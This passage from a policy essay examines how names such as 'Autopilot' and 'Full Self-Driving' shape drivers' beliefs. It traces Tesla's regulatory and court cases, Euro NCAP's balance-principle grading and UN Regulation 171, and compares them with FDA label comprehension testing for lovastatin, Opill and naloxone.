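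On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry, RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. The agency was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the update. Part of the remedy also required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Making a remedy optional limits what it can achieve, because the people most confident in a system have the least reason to accept extra supervision.

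NHTSA has since turned to the performance of Full Self-Driving itself. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that in October 2025 the agency began investigating 2.88 million vehicles after linking the system to 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes. The cars had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. A supervising driver may be able to prevent the resulting crash, but these are failures of capability, which a more accurate name would not fix.

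### Evidence that names affect expectations

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, tested the effect of system names in a 2019 survey of about 2,000 drivers. It asked them what they thought would be safe to do while using Level 2 systems called Autopilot, Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, ProPilot Assist and Driving Assistant Plus. It did not identify the carmakers or explain how the systems worked. About 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with no more than 33% for any other system.

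That is a large difference between products that all required supervision. However, some respondents had probably heard of Autopilot, so their answers may partly reflect years of publicity about Tesla. The survey also included people who might never use such a car, and it recorded opinions rather than driving behavior.

An experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety used invented names to avoid the influence of familiar brands. Participants learned about the same driver-assistance system under the name "AutonoDrive" or "DriveAssist", and those in the AutonoDrive group expected more of it. But the AutonoDrive material also emphasised what the system could do, while the DriveAssist material emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. The experiment therefore shows that marketing as a whole can change expectations, but not how much of the change comes from the name.

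After German regulators objected to "Autopilot" in 2016, Tesla defended itself with an online survey of its German customers. Korosec (2016) reported in *Tesla to Germany* that, according to the company, 98% understood what the system did and what its limits were. Owners may well understand Autopilot better than the general public does, because they have driven the car and seen its warnings. But even a small share of mistaken owners can matter when the mistake can kill someone. If 2% of the owners of the cars in the 2023 recall had misunderstood Autopilot, about 40,000 people would have been mistaken.

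Survey results also depend on the question. In one survey reported by Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, 76% of Americans knew they could not buy a true self-driving car, but only 33% said a car with "full self-driving capability" would need constant attention. These answers are compatible, because a person can know that no car drives itself and still think "full self-driving capability" means a car that would. A regulator interested in advertising should pay particular attention to the second answer, because it concerns how readers understand the seller's words.

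### California's case against the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies that make and sell cars in the state and can suspend a licence for misleading advertising. The Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) complained that neither the DMV nor the FTC had acted on their earlier request, and blamed Tesla's marketing for three deaths.

The California DMV began investigating Tesla in 2021. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the case concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat." Tesla had published these statements from May 2021, when none of the cars it advertised could operate without supervision.

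Tesla argued in 2023 that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also argued that the First Amendment protected its choice of words. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers pointed to its many disclosures that drivers must supervise the car. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) adds that they said "capability" referred to the future, when software updates would enable the cars to drive themselves. Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge, allowed the case to proceed.

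Cox heard the evidence over five days in July 2025. Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims* reported at the time that the DMV planned to call only two witnesses, an officer who had investigated Tesla's advertising and a legal expert on automated driving. The department argued that caveats elsewhere in Tesla's materials could not excuse a prominent term that misled the public.

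The judge largely agreed. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* describes the decision, though the site openly holds that Tesla deceived its customers. Cox considered the advertising itself and surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims. She concluded that a reasonable person could take "Autopilot" to mean that the car did not need their constant attention, though she did not find the term unambiguously false. In her view, Tesla had used the word's ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some ability to deny doing so.

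She was harsher about "Full Self-Driving", which she called "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual." She rejected Tesla's argument that no reasonable person would take the phrase literally. She also rejected its argument that the website had described a future product, because Tesla had written the claim in the present tense.

The DMV could show that "Full Self-Driving" was false just by comparing the words with what the car could do. The finding on "Autopilot" depended instead on what the word was likely to make people think, so the surveys could serve as evidence. Tesla's own polling may have damaged its case. Electrek reports that a poll presented by the company's expert found that the names had left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do.

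Tesla's written warnings were not a successful defense in either case. The judge found the advertising misleading even though Tesla maintained that customers could not buy or use the features without encountering the warnings. In 2017, by contrast, NHTSA listed Tesla's warnings among the reasons the design was acceptable. A warning may tell a careful reader how to use a product without correcting the impression that the product's name creates.

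Judge Cox proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, which Tesla called "draconian". Tesla builds about half a million cars a year at its Californian factory, so even a month's suspension would have been costly. Cox declined to order compensation for customers because the case had not established how much money the misleading statements had cost them. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It postponed the suspension of the manufacturing licence indefinitely and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the suspension of its dealer licence would take effect.

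Tesla changed its marketing in time to avoid a suspension. It had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it now stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on February 17 that this was sufficient. The announcement mentions no test of whether buyers understood the new name better. "Supervised" is more accurate, but it follows "Full Self-Driving", which the judge had found to be false, and a survey would be needed to learn how people interpret the combination.

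Nearly five years passed between the May 2021 advertisements and the DMV's acceptance of the changes, and people continued to buy and drive the cars throughout.

In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, Tesla asked a California court to overturn the false advertising ruling. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the DMV presented no evidence of actual confusion among Californian consumers.

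Tesla's point about the evidence is fair, but how much it matters depends on the purpose of the law. A regulator that must find people who were actually confused has to wait until an advertisement has misled them. A rule based on what a reasonable person would probably think lets the regulator act sooner, at the risk of banning a name that few people misunderstand. Good surveys of people similar to the product's buyers can reduce that risk.

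### Crash victims and buyers in court

Private lawsuits raise the question of belief differently, because a plaintiff usually has to connect the company's conduct to their own loss. Tesla won the first two jury trials over Autopilot crashes, both in California in 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that the plaintiffs argued the system had malfunctioned and steered the car off course. In the second trial, Tesla's lawyers replied that only a person could have turned the wheel so sharply. Both disputes were about what the technology had done, and the juries did not accept that it was to blame.

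The Benavides case arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot without paying attention to the road when the car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reports testimony from Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, that Tesla had not done enough to prevent misuse. At the time, the company did not block Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

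Cummings also told the jury that Tesla's public statements that its cars could drive without human involvement can make drivers complacent and lead them to misunderstand the technology (Insurance Journal, *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot*, 2025). Tesla answered, as it had in California, that such statements were about the future. It also blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and overriding the cruise control before the car left the road. No technology on the market in 2019, it said, would have prevented the crash.

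In August 2025 the jury held Tesla partly responsible, and its share of the damages was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the decision "wrong" and said it would set back safety across the industry (Axios, *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry*, 2025). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Electrek reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial and settled at least four other Autopilot cases after losing.

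The verdict shows that a driver's carelessness does not necessarily excuse a manufacturer whose design and marketing made that carelessness more likely. It is unclear how much the marketing mattered, because the jury could blame Tesla for failing to restrict where Autopilot worked, for how it described the system, or for both. Still, in a trial about one crash, the jury can examine in detail what a single driver knew and did, which is impractical when thousands of people say that the same company misled them.

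Tesla buyers faced this difficulty when they sued over a different claim. Tesla's website had stated that cars sold since October 2016 contained the hardware needed for full self-driving. Customers who had paid extra for the software said this was false. They wanted their money back, and they could sue without having been in a crash.

The first obstacle for owners who sued was the arbitration agreement in their purchase contract. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that four owners had agreed to resolve disputes individually through private arbitration when they bought their cars online (Carrier Management, 2023). A fifth owner, who had not signed such an agreement, had waited too long to sue.

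Buyers had more success in August 2025, when Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of Californians to sue as a class, so that one case decides all their claims. A class action requires the important questions to have the same answer for every member. Lin had no record of which pages each person had read, so she relied on inference. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, quotes her reasoning that almost everyone who spends thousands of dollars on such a package would first read the seller's description of it. Tesla sold the packages directly through its website and was the main source of information about them. Lin thought the few other sources, such as YouTube videos and news articles, would have reinforced Tesla's message.

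On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned her orders. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges found too many individual questions about what buyers had read before paying. The plaintiffs could not show that every class member had seen the hardware claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues without the class. The buyers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

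A buyer could also see a statement without being misled by it. One buyer might have read the hardware claim and believed it, another might have read it and doubted it, and a third might have got the same idea from a friend who owned a Tesla. All three could have overestimated what the car would eventually do, but only the first was clearly misled by Tesla's website. A survey could estimate how many buyers held the mistaken belief without showing which of them got it from Tesla.

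This leaves people with relatively small losses in the weakest position. The family of someone who dies in a crash may be able to afford years of litigation, because the potential damages are large. Few people would do the same over a software package that recently cost $8,000, and fewer still over a chatbot subscription. The California DMV could make Tesla change its advertising without identifying individual victims, but its decision did not refund any buyers.

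## Driver-assistance ratings and rules that count what drivers believe

American agencies and courts examined Autopilot's name and design only after people had bought the cars and some had crashed. In Europe, two bodies consider a system's name and design earlier. Euro NCAP, a car-safety organisation backed by several European governments and by motoring, consumer and insurance groups, grades driver-assistance systems to advise buyers, but a poor grade does not stop a company from selling the car. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes technical regulations that national authorities apply when they decide whether to approve a type of vehicle.

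### How Euro NCAP grades assisted driving

Euro NCAP first tested highway assist systems in 2018 and began grading them in 2020. Its original rules, the *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), give each car three scores out of 100.

Vehicle Assistance measures what the system can do. Testers let the car approach a stationary target at speeds from 70 to 130 kilometres per hour, have other vehicles cut in front of it, and send it through an S-shaped bend at three speeds. They also check whether it slows for a lower speed limit. Braking earns points here only if the cruise control does it fairly gently.

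Safety Backup measures what happens when something goes wrong. Testers cover the camera or radar to see whether the system shuts down and warns the driver. They then test how the car responds to a driver who ignores every alert, and repeat the collision tests with the emergency brakes included.

Driver Engagement measures how well the product keeps a person involved in the driving. It has four parts, each worth 25 points:

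- Consumer information covers the system's name (10 points), marketing, quick-start guide and handbook (5 points each).
- System status covers how clearly the car shows which functions are on.
- Driver monitoring covers how the car checks that the driver is attending.
- Driving collaboration covers what happens when the driver steers while the system is on, for example to avoid a pothole.

Under the naming rule, a name scores 10 points if it includes "assist" or a variant, 5 if it is neutral, and 0 if it includes "auto", "pilot" or another term implying more automation than the car offers. Marketing scores either 5 points or 0, and a single picture of a driver with no hands on the wheel can be enough to lose them.

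Euro NCAP combines Vehicle Assistance and Driver Engagement using what it calls the balance principle, and then adds Safety Backup:

Assistance Competence = the lower of Vehicle Assistance and Driver Engagement

Total = Assistance Competence + Safety Backup

A total of 160 out of 200 earns "Very Good", 140 "Good", 120 "Moderate" and 100 "Entry". Under the rule, a maker gains nothing from a more capable system unless the car also keeps the driver engaged to the same degree. Tough, Grover and Avery, who worked on the scheme at Thatcham Research, a British centre that partnered with Euro NCAP, explain the reasoning in *Safety Grading Scheme for Highway Assisted Driving Technology*. They argue that a driver's engagement depends both on what the driver already believes about the system and on the feedback the car gives on the road.

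### The 2020 Tesla Model 3

The Model 3 was graded Moderate because of the balance principle, under which only the lower of its Vehicle Assistance and Driver Engagement scores counted. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model 3 Autopilot* (2020) gave the car 91.7 for Vehicle Assistance, with full marks for cruise control and steering, but only 36.5 for Driver Engagement. Adding the 36.5 to its 95 for Safety Backup gave a total of 131.5.

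The Mercedes GLE, tested in the same round, was slightly less capable. Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz GLE Active Distance Assist DISTRONIC with Active Steering Assist* (2020) gives it 86.9 for Vehicle Assistance and 85 for Driver Engagement, so the rule lowered its score by less than two points. The table compares both cars with a newer Tesla, whose scores come from Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025). The last row shows what each car would have scored if Vehicle Assistance had counted in full.

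| | Model 3 (2020) | Mercedes GLE (2020) | Model S (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer information | 10.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| System status | 16.5 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| Driver monitoring | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Driving collaboration | 0.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| **Driver Engagement** | 36.5 | 85.0 | 30.9 |
| **Vehicle Assistance** | 91.7 | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| **Safety Backup** | 95.0 | 89.5 | 94.8 |
| Total under the balance principle | 131.5 | 174.5 | 125.7 |
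| Grade | Moderate | Very Good | Moderate |
| Total without the balance principle | 186.7 | 176.4 | 190.9 |

Without the rule, the Model 3 would have been rated Very Good and ranked above the GLE. Tough and colleagues list the car's total as 135, but the component scores do not add up to that, and press reports at the time, including NDTV's, gave 131. Either total earns a Moderate rating.

Euro NCAP called Tesla's name "Autopilot" inappropriate because it suggests full automation. It found that the promotional material gave the same impression, although the handbook described the system's limits correctly. The name and the marketing therefore earned no points. If Tesla had sold the same car with the same software under a name containing "assist", its total would have risen by 10 points to 141.5, and its grade to Good.

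However, the name and advertising account for only 15 of the 63.5 points missing from the Model 3's Driver Engagement score. The largest loss, 25 points, came from the steering. Autopilot resisted when the driver steered and then switched itself off, which NHTSA later criticised too. Euro NCAP (2020) described the system as "more authoritarian than cooperative" and thought the steering gave the impression that either the car or the driver was in full control, with nothing in between.

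This makes the score useful for correcting the idea that misperception comes only from what companies say, since drivers also learn what to expect from how the car behaves. Drivers who nudge the wheel and feel the car yield are reminded every few minutes that they and the car are both steering, which no label can do.

But the Mercedes result exposes a weakness in the early scoring. The GLE had no camera watching the driver and, like the Tesla, checked for engagement only through the steering wheel. Both cars received 10 points for driver monitoring because they met the legal minimum, which then required a visual warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel and an audible one within 30. As in the American crashes, a driver could satisfy the system by keeping a hand on the wheel, even while looking away from the road.

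### Later versions and results

The balance formula and the grade boundaries have not changed since 2020. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2024) extended the tests to roads between towns and added motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. In explaining why names matter, the 2020 version stated that information supplied before use "will" influence drivers' expectations, and the 2024 version changed this to "may".

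The larger changes concern how the car monitors the driver. In 2020, a car could earn 10 of the 25 monitoring points by meeting the legal minimum and the other 15 with a system, such as a camera, that observed the driver directly. Euro NCAP's current *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards only 5 points for checking for hands on the wheel. The other 20 depend on how the car handles temporary inattention, which includes long looks away from the road, repeated short glances and phone use.

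Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2025), written for tests from January 2026, first linked the grade to Euro NCAP's better-known star rating, which covers the safety of the whole car. A car that offers assisted driving now earns nothing in the driver-monitoring part of the star rating unless it scores at least half the available points in each of driving collaboration and driver monitoring. Both Teslas in the table scored below half in both areas under the rules in force when they were tested. The system's name and marketing are not part of this link, so they cannot lose a car a star through it.

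Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), the most recent large set of results, covers nine cars and shows that Tesla's scores had changed little. Four cars earned Very Good, led by the Porsche Macan with 85% for Assistance Competence and 92% for Safety Backup. The Renault 5, a much cheaper car, also earned Very Good with 73% and 92%. The Tesla Model S scored 30% and 94%, and its system was still called Autopilot. To reach Good, Tesla would no longer have been able to just rename the system. It would also have had to fix its marketing, and even then the total would have been 140.7, barely above the threshold.

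A buyer who sees only the grade "Moderate" cannot tell a fairly ordinary system from a very capable one that may lead its driver to trust it too much. The MG ZS also earned Moderate in 2025, with 65% for Assistance Competence and 62% for Safety Backup. Its backup was much weaker than the Tesla's, but it had no comparable imbalance. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* acknowledges that unbalanced cars with a good safety backup end up in this category.

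Adding Safety Backup also lets a car make up for poor engagement. With a perfect backup score, a car needs only 20 points for Driver Engagement to earn Moderate. This is defensible, since an emergency brake can prevent a crash whatever the driver believes. But the backup has limits, which matter most when the driver has stopped paying attention.

### Whether the ratings changed cars or drivers

Carmakers seem to respond to the grades. Tough and colleagues compare the Nissan Juke, which scored 134 in 2020, with the Nissan Qashqai, which scored 167 in 2022 after the company added functions such as slowing for junctions and roundabouts. Another maker improved its steering through a software update and moved from Moderate to Good. The Juke and the Qashqai are different models, and Nissan might have made the improvements anyway, but the scheme at least gave it a reason to make them.

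Both examples are improvements in what the car can do. Neither shows that a company changed a name or an advertisement to win points, and Tesla kept the name "Autopilot" through five years of criticism from Euro NCAP. The formula may help explain this, because a name affects the grade only if Driver Engagement is the lower of the two scores. A system that scores 50 for assistance and 70 for engagement could lose 10 engagement points for a misleading name and keep the same total.

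Only one of the 21 cars in the paper by Tough and colleagues showed an apparent imbalance. That could mean most makers had designed sensible systems, or that the scheme mainly sorts cars by technical ability and its most distinctive rule seldom applies.

The paper reports scores and grades but includes no driver survey or crash rates. Euro NCAP awards points for features that its experts think will produce accurate expectations, but it does not ask drivers what they expect of a car. A point for a quick-start guide counts as much as a point for steering through a bend. Some of these choices rest on reasonable evidence, such as the American naming studies, which found that people expect more of a system called "Autopilot". But nobody can infer from a Driver Engagement score of 85 that the car's drivers know what it can do, or that they crash less often than drivers of a car that scored 60.

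Monitoring drivers also may not solve the problem of their mistaken beliefs. Tough and colleagues quote a 2018 study by Tivesten and others, whose title describes incorrect predictions by drivers "despite eyes on threat and hands on wheel". A driver can look straight at an obstacle and still wait for the car to deal with it. A camera that only tracks gaze would give no warning in that case.

### UN Regulation 171

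UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) makes drivers' over-reliance a consideration in official approval. It covers "driver control assistance systems", its term for Level 2 systems, and took effect in September 2024. The manufacturer submits its design for audit, authorities test the car on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer then monitors how the system performs in use. If the vehicle type meets the requirements, the authority must approve it.

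The regulation's introduction says, much as Euro NCAP does, that the better a system is, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it, to the point of confusing it with full automation. Regulators who judge only technical performance could therefore approve a system whose reliability makes its rare failures more dangerous.

The regulation addresses this mainly by requiring the car to monitor the driver. The car must check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both, and give distinct warnings if the driver seems disengaged. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop itself. According to the regulation, these monitoring systems look for physical signs and cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

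Manufacturers must also supply information that helps drivers avoid overestimating the system. UNECE again acknowledges a limit, which is that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand this information. An authority could still require the manufacturer to test whether a sample of drivers understands it, but the introduction does not propose this.

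UNECE reserves "shall" for requirements that a system must always meet, and uses "shall aim to" for those it may not always be able to meet. The introduction says that systems "shall aim to" prevent reasonably foreseeable misuse. The wording on marketing is weaker still, since terms that national authorities have deemed misleading "should not be used" to promote these systems. Each national authority decides which terms are misleading, so one may accept a term that another rejects.

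CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, helped develop the regulation and welcomed the result, stressing that the driver stays fully responsible. Safety campaigners have been more concerned about what came next.

In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed new standards that let driver-assistance systems do more. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that a car may overtake or make other manoeuvres without asking the driver to confirm. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways if the car can detect that they are looking ahead, but must keep them on the wheel on other roads, including city streets.

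When carmakers first proposed hands-off assistance at UNECE, they argued that driver monitoring could deal with the risk, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP launches ratings for advanced driver assistance systems* (2020). ETSC replied that this would work only if the monitoring could detect whether a driver was paying attention, for every driver and in every situation. It preferred a rule that any driver could understand, in which hands-on means the person is driving and hands-off means the car is. It also cited the Dutch Safety Board, which had found that drivers of hands-on systems already overestimated them and did not know their limits.

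ETSC's argument is about what drivers believe as much as whether they pay attention. Drivers draw conclusions about what a car can do from being allowed to let go of the wheel, and this permission probably influences them more than a sentence in the handbook. However, a camera that watches the eyes may catch some inattentive drivers whom a steering-wheel sensor would miss. Europe is badly placed to find out which effect is larger because, as ETSC points out, the European Union has no central agency like NHTSA in the United States to collect data on crashes involving these systems and investigate them. ETSC wants the EU to create one, and to make sure that companies do not mislead consumers with terms such as "Full Self-Driving" for cars that still need a driver.

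The new rules may soon make it legal to drive hands-free on motorways, but Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol still gives a picture of a driver with no hands on the wheel as an example of misleading marketing.

### Marketing bans in Britain and China

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two criminal offences for misleading marketing. The first is committed when a business uses certain words or symbols, listed by ministers in regulations, for a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving. The second covers any marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

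The Act's offences take effect only once ministers bring them into force, and the first also has no effect until ministers decide which words to restrict. The government consulted on the list in 2025 and planned at the time to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

Each offence makes up for a weakness in the other. A list tells a company in advance which words it may not print, and a prosecutor need not prove that anyone misunderstood them, but a marketing department can invent a word that is not on the list. The offence of confusing marketing would cover the new word, but a court would have to decide how ordinary buyers read it, the question that took up most of the Autopilot argument in California.

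China acted faster. In April 2025, a few weeks after three people died in the crash of a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance, the industry ministry summoned carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do. According to press accounts of the meeting, advertisements could no longer use terms such as "autonomous driving". The ministry also tightened control over software updates so that companies could not test unfinished features on their customers. In September 2025 it proposed a compulsory safety standard for these systems, with requirements for monitoring the driver.

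An order of this kind can remove a word from advertisements within days, whereas the California case took nearly five years. But it does not undo the impression the word has already made on owners or change how the car behaves. Changing the name and marketing would have recovered 15 points in the Model 3's score, while 48.5 points depended on what the driver saw and felt behind the wheel.

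## Testing whether buyers understand a label before a medicine is approved

Euro NCAP gives a car points for a clear handbook without checking that any driver has understood it. By contrast, before a company can sell a prescription drug over the counter, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually requires it to show that ordinary people can work out from the package whether the drug suits them and how to take it. By then the FDA generally knows that the drug works, because doctors have been prescribing it for years, but it knows much less about how people will use the drug without needing a prescription.

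### What the FDA asks companies to test

A label comprehension study tests whether people understand a drug's label. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends recruiting a broad mix of people, for example in shopping malls, whether or not they want the drug. Participants can look at the label throughout, so the study doesn't test memory. An interviewer might describe a pregnant woman who wants to take the drug and ask whether that would be okay. The interviewer then asks why, because someone who guesses has a 50% chance of being right. The guidance also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, since people who don't know the answer may choose it because it sounds sensible.

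The company decides in advance which messages matter most and sets a target for the share of participants who should understand each one, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. For the most serious warnings the target is usually 90%, according to FDA (2023), a briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in who took part, must reach the target, so in a study of 710 people about 92% must understand the warning.

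The FDA typically asks that about a third of study participants have limited literacy, meaning they read at or below an eighth-grade level, because roughly a third of Americans do. These participants often score much lower than the others, so a study with too few of them makes a label look clearer than it is. Federal regulations also require that people with low comprehension be likely to understand a nonprescription label.

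A person can understand a warning without recognising that it applies to them. A self-selection study therefore asks each participant, "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) says that interviewers should take a medical history only afterwards, because asking about diabetes first, for example, would hint at which warning to look for. The history then shows whether the participant answered correctly. Before the study starts, a company may also define which incorrect answers it will treat as acceptable, such as a "yes" from someone who knows that a drug is for people aged 55 and over but will turn 55 within a month.

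Neither study shows what people do with the drug at home. To find out, the FDA can ask for an actual-use study, in which participants take the drug for weeks or months and report how they used it. This only approximates ordinary use, because consent forms, diaries and calls from nurses remind participants to pay attention.

### Lovastatin and the wrong customers

Merck asked three times to sell the cholesterol drug lovastatin (Mevacor) without a prescription. The Hospitalist reports that in 2000 the FDA and its advisers rejected a 10-milligram dose over concerns about safety and effectiveness. When Merck returned in 2005 with a 20-milligram dose, the advisers agreed that it was effective and safe to use without monitoring the liver. They still voted 20 to 3 against approval because patients could not correctly judge whether the drug was right for them, according to Pink Sheet's *Mevacor Daily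 OTC Switch Rejected Based On Patient Inability To Self Select*.

The main problem was that many people chose lovastatin without qualifying for it. In a mock pharmacy, only 10% of the people who opted to take the drug met the strict criteria on its label, CBS News reported. Many of those who chose correctly had relied on a doctor's advice. According to MDedge's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch*, most of the advisers doubted that customers would consult a doctor as often once they could buy the drug without a prescription.

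Merck tried again in 2007 to sell its statin Mevacor over the counter. FDA staff called the drug "reasonably safe and effective" for suitable patients who used it properly, but thought Merck had not shown that consumers understood the label well enough (KFF Health News, *FDA Panel Considers Allowing Over-the-Counter Sales of Low-Dose Cholesterol Medication*). In a study of 1,500 people, about a quarter would have taken the pills although their risk was too low to justify it (KFF Health News, *FDA Panel Rejects Merck Statin Mevacor for OTC Status*). William Shrank, one of the FDA's advisers, said that "the patients couldn't figure out whether the drug was for them" (Philadelphia Inquirer, *FDA advisers nix OTC bid for Mevacor*, 2007). The advisers voted 11 to 2 that the study did not show that consumers could choose appropriately, and 10 to 2 against approval (The Hospitalist).

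These results do not show how much the label improved between 2005 and 2007, because the 10% is a share of the people who chose the drug and the quarter is a share of everyone in the later study. But both show why a good drug can be hard to sell safely without a prescription. To judge whether lovastatin suited them, shoppers had to know their cholesterol levels and other risks, which people cannot tell from how they feel.

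Merck argued that over-the-counter sales would bring treatment to millions of people with moderately high cholesterol. Some of them would have benefited, so rejecting the drug also had a downside, which a study of mistaken purchases does not measure.

### Opill and the choice of denominator

In June 2022, HRA Pharma applied to sell Opill, a daily contraceptive pill, without a prescription. The FDA had approved its active ingredient, norgestrel, as a prescription contraceptive in 1973. The pill is unsafe for women who have or have had breast cancer, and it works reliably only if a woman takes it at about the same time every day.

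The company tested the label on 477 people, aiming for 90% of them to understand each of 14 important messages. It missed the target on seven, according to the FDA. Almost everyone (99%) understood that they should take one tablet every day, but only 84% understood that women with a history of breast cancer should not use it. The label also told people with other cancers to ask a doctor first, and some participants applied that advice to breast cancer. Participants with limited literacy did much worse on some messages. Only 71% of them understood when to use a condom after a late or missed tablet, compared with 88% of the others.

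Women with a history of breast cancer did better. In a separate self-selection study, 195 of 206 (95%) correctly said that Opill was not for them, which met the 90% target. They may have read the warning more carefully because it concerned them. Only ten had limited literacy, however, so the result probably overstates how well women with this history would do in general. The FDA counted four women as wrong because they said they would ask a doctor. The label told them not to use the pill at all, and someone who reads that as advice to consult a doctor might start taking it while waiting for an appointment.

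A broader study asked 1,772 people whether Opill was okay for them. The FDA's reviewers classified the answers as follows.

| | Pill was suitable | Pill was not suitable, or they should have asked a doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was okay to use | 1,483 | 67 |
| Did not say it was okay | 197 | 25 |

The study's success rate depends on which participants are counted. Overall, 85% of participants chose correctly. Of those who said the pill was okay for them, 96% were right. But of the 92 people who should have said no or asked a doctor, only 27% did. The FDA considered the last figure the most important because it covers the people a wrong choice could harm.

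The company counted 66 correct decisions among 78 people, or 85%. It disagreed with the FDA about whom the pill suited, and it also counted decisions as correct when people said the pill was okay for them but then declined to buy it. The FDA rejected counting those decisions as correct because people can decline for other reasons, such as the price. However, participants could not leave to ask a doctor and come back, so the study may have made some of them look less careful than they would be in a real pharmacy.

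The actual-use study had a worse problem. Of its 883 users, 261 (30%) reported taking more tablets than they had received. Participants recorded the tablets they took in an electronic diary for up to 24 weeks. They could fill in several past days at once, and the company paid them for each completed day. The 261 users had probably over-reported, but neither the company nor the FDA could establish why, so the study couldn't reliably show whether people would take the pill every day.

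The FDA approved Opill anyway in July 2023. Karen Murry, the deputy director of the FDA's nonprescription drug office, explains why in *Decisional Memorandum* (2023). She compared Opill with what people would otherwise use. More than a third of participants in the actual-use study had been using no contraception when they joined. Based on the methods all participants were using then, FDA staff estimated that 38 to 41% would become pregnant within a year. With nonprescription Opill, the rate might be 7% or somewhat higher. Murry expected a few women with hormone-sensitive cancers to use the pill by mistake, but thought that preventing many unintended pregnancies would outweigh that harm.

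The FDA's different decisions on Opill and lovastatin can be reconciled, even though many people for whom each drug was unsuitable failed to recognise this. The share of all participants who wrongly chose the drug was about 4% for Opill and about a quarter for lovastatin. Opill also had a clearer advantage over what its buyers were already using. The FDA describes its thresholds as targets, not "hard stops", and a regulator that treated the 27% as an automatic failure would have ignored both differences.

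That flexibility gives a company less reason to improve its label, because it can miss half its comprehension targets and still win approval. Even when a company measures what users believe, the measurements may not decide the outcome. The advisers voted unanimously for Opill, but Murry notes that they generally relied on their clinical experience or earlier research, and showed little concern about the flaws in the company's studies.

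### Naloxone and a label written by the regulator

Naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose. By 2016, overdose deaths in the United States had doubled in six years to more than 42,000, and the FDA wanted more people to be able to buy naloxone. Manufacturers told the agency that the cost and effort of consumer studies discouraged them from applying. The FDA therefore wrote a model label itself, with pictures of each step, and paid a contractor to test it. Scott Gottlieb, then FDA commissioner, called this "an unprecedented step" when the agency released the label in January 2019 (American Hospital Association, 2019).

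The label comprehension test for over-the-counter naloxone had 710 participants. Many were opioid users or their family and friends, the people most likely to need the drug (Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020, *FDA initiative for drug facts label for over-the-counter naloxone*). Each participant read the label and then described what they would do if a friend had overdosed. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* reports that the label met six of its eight targets.

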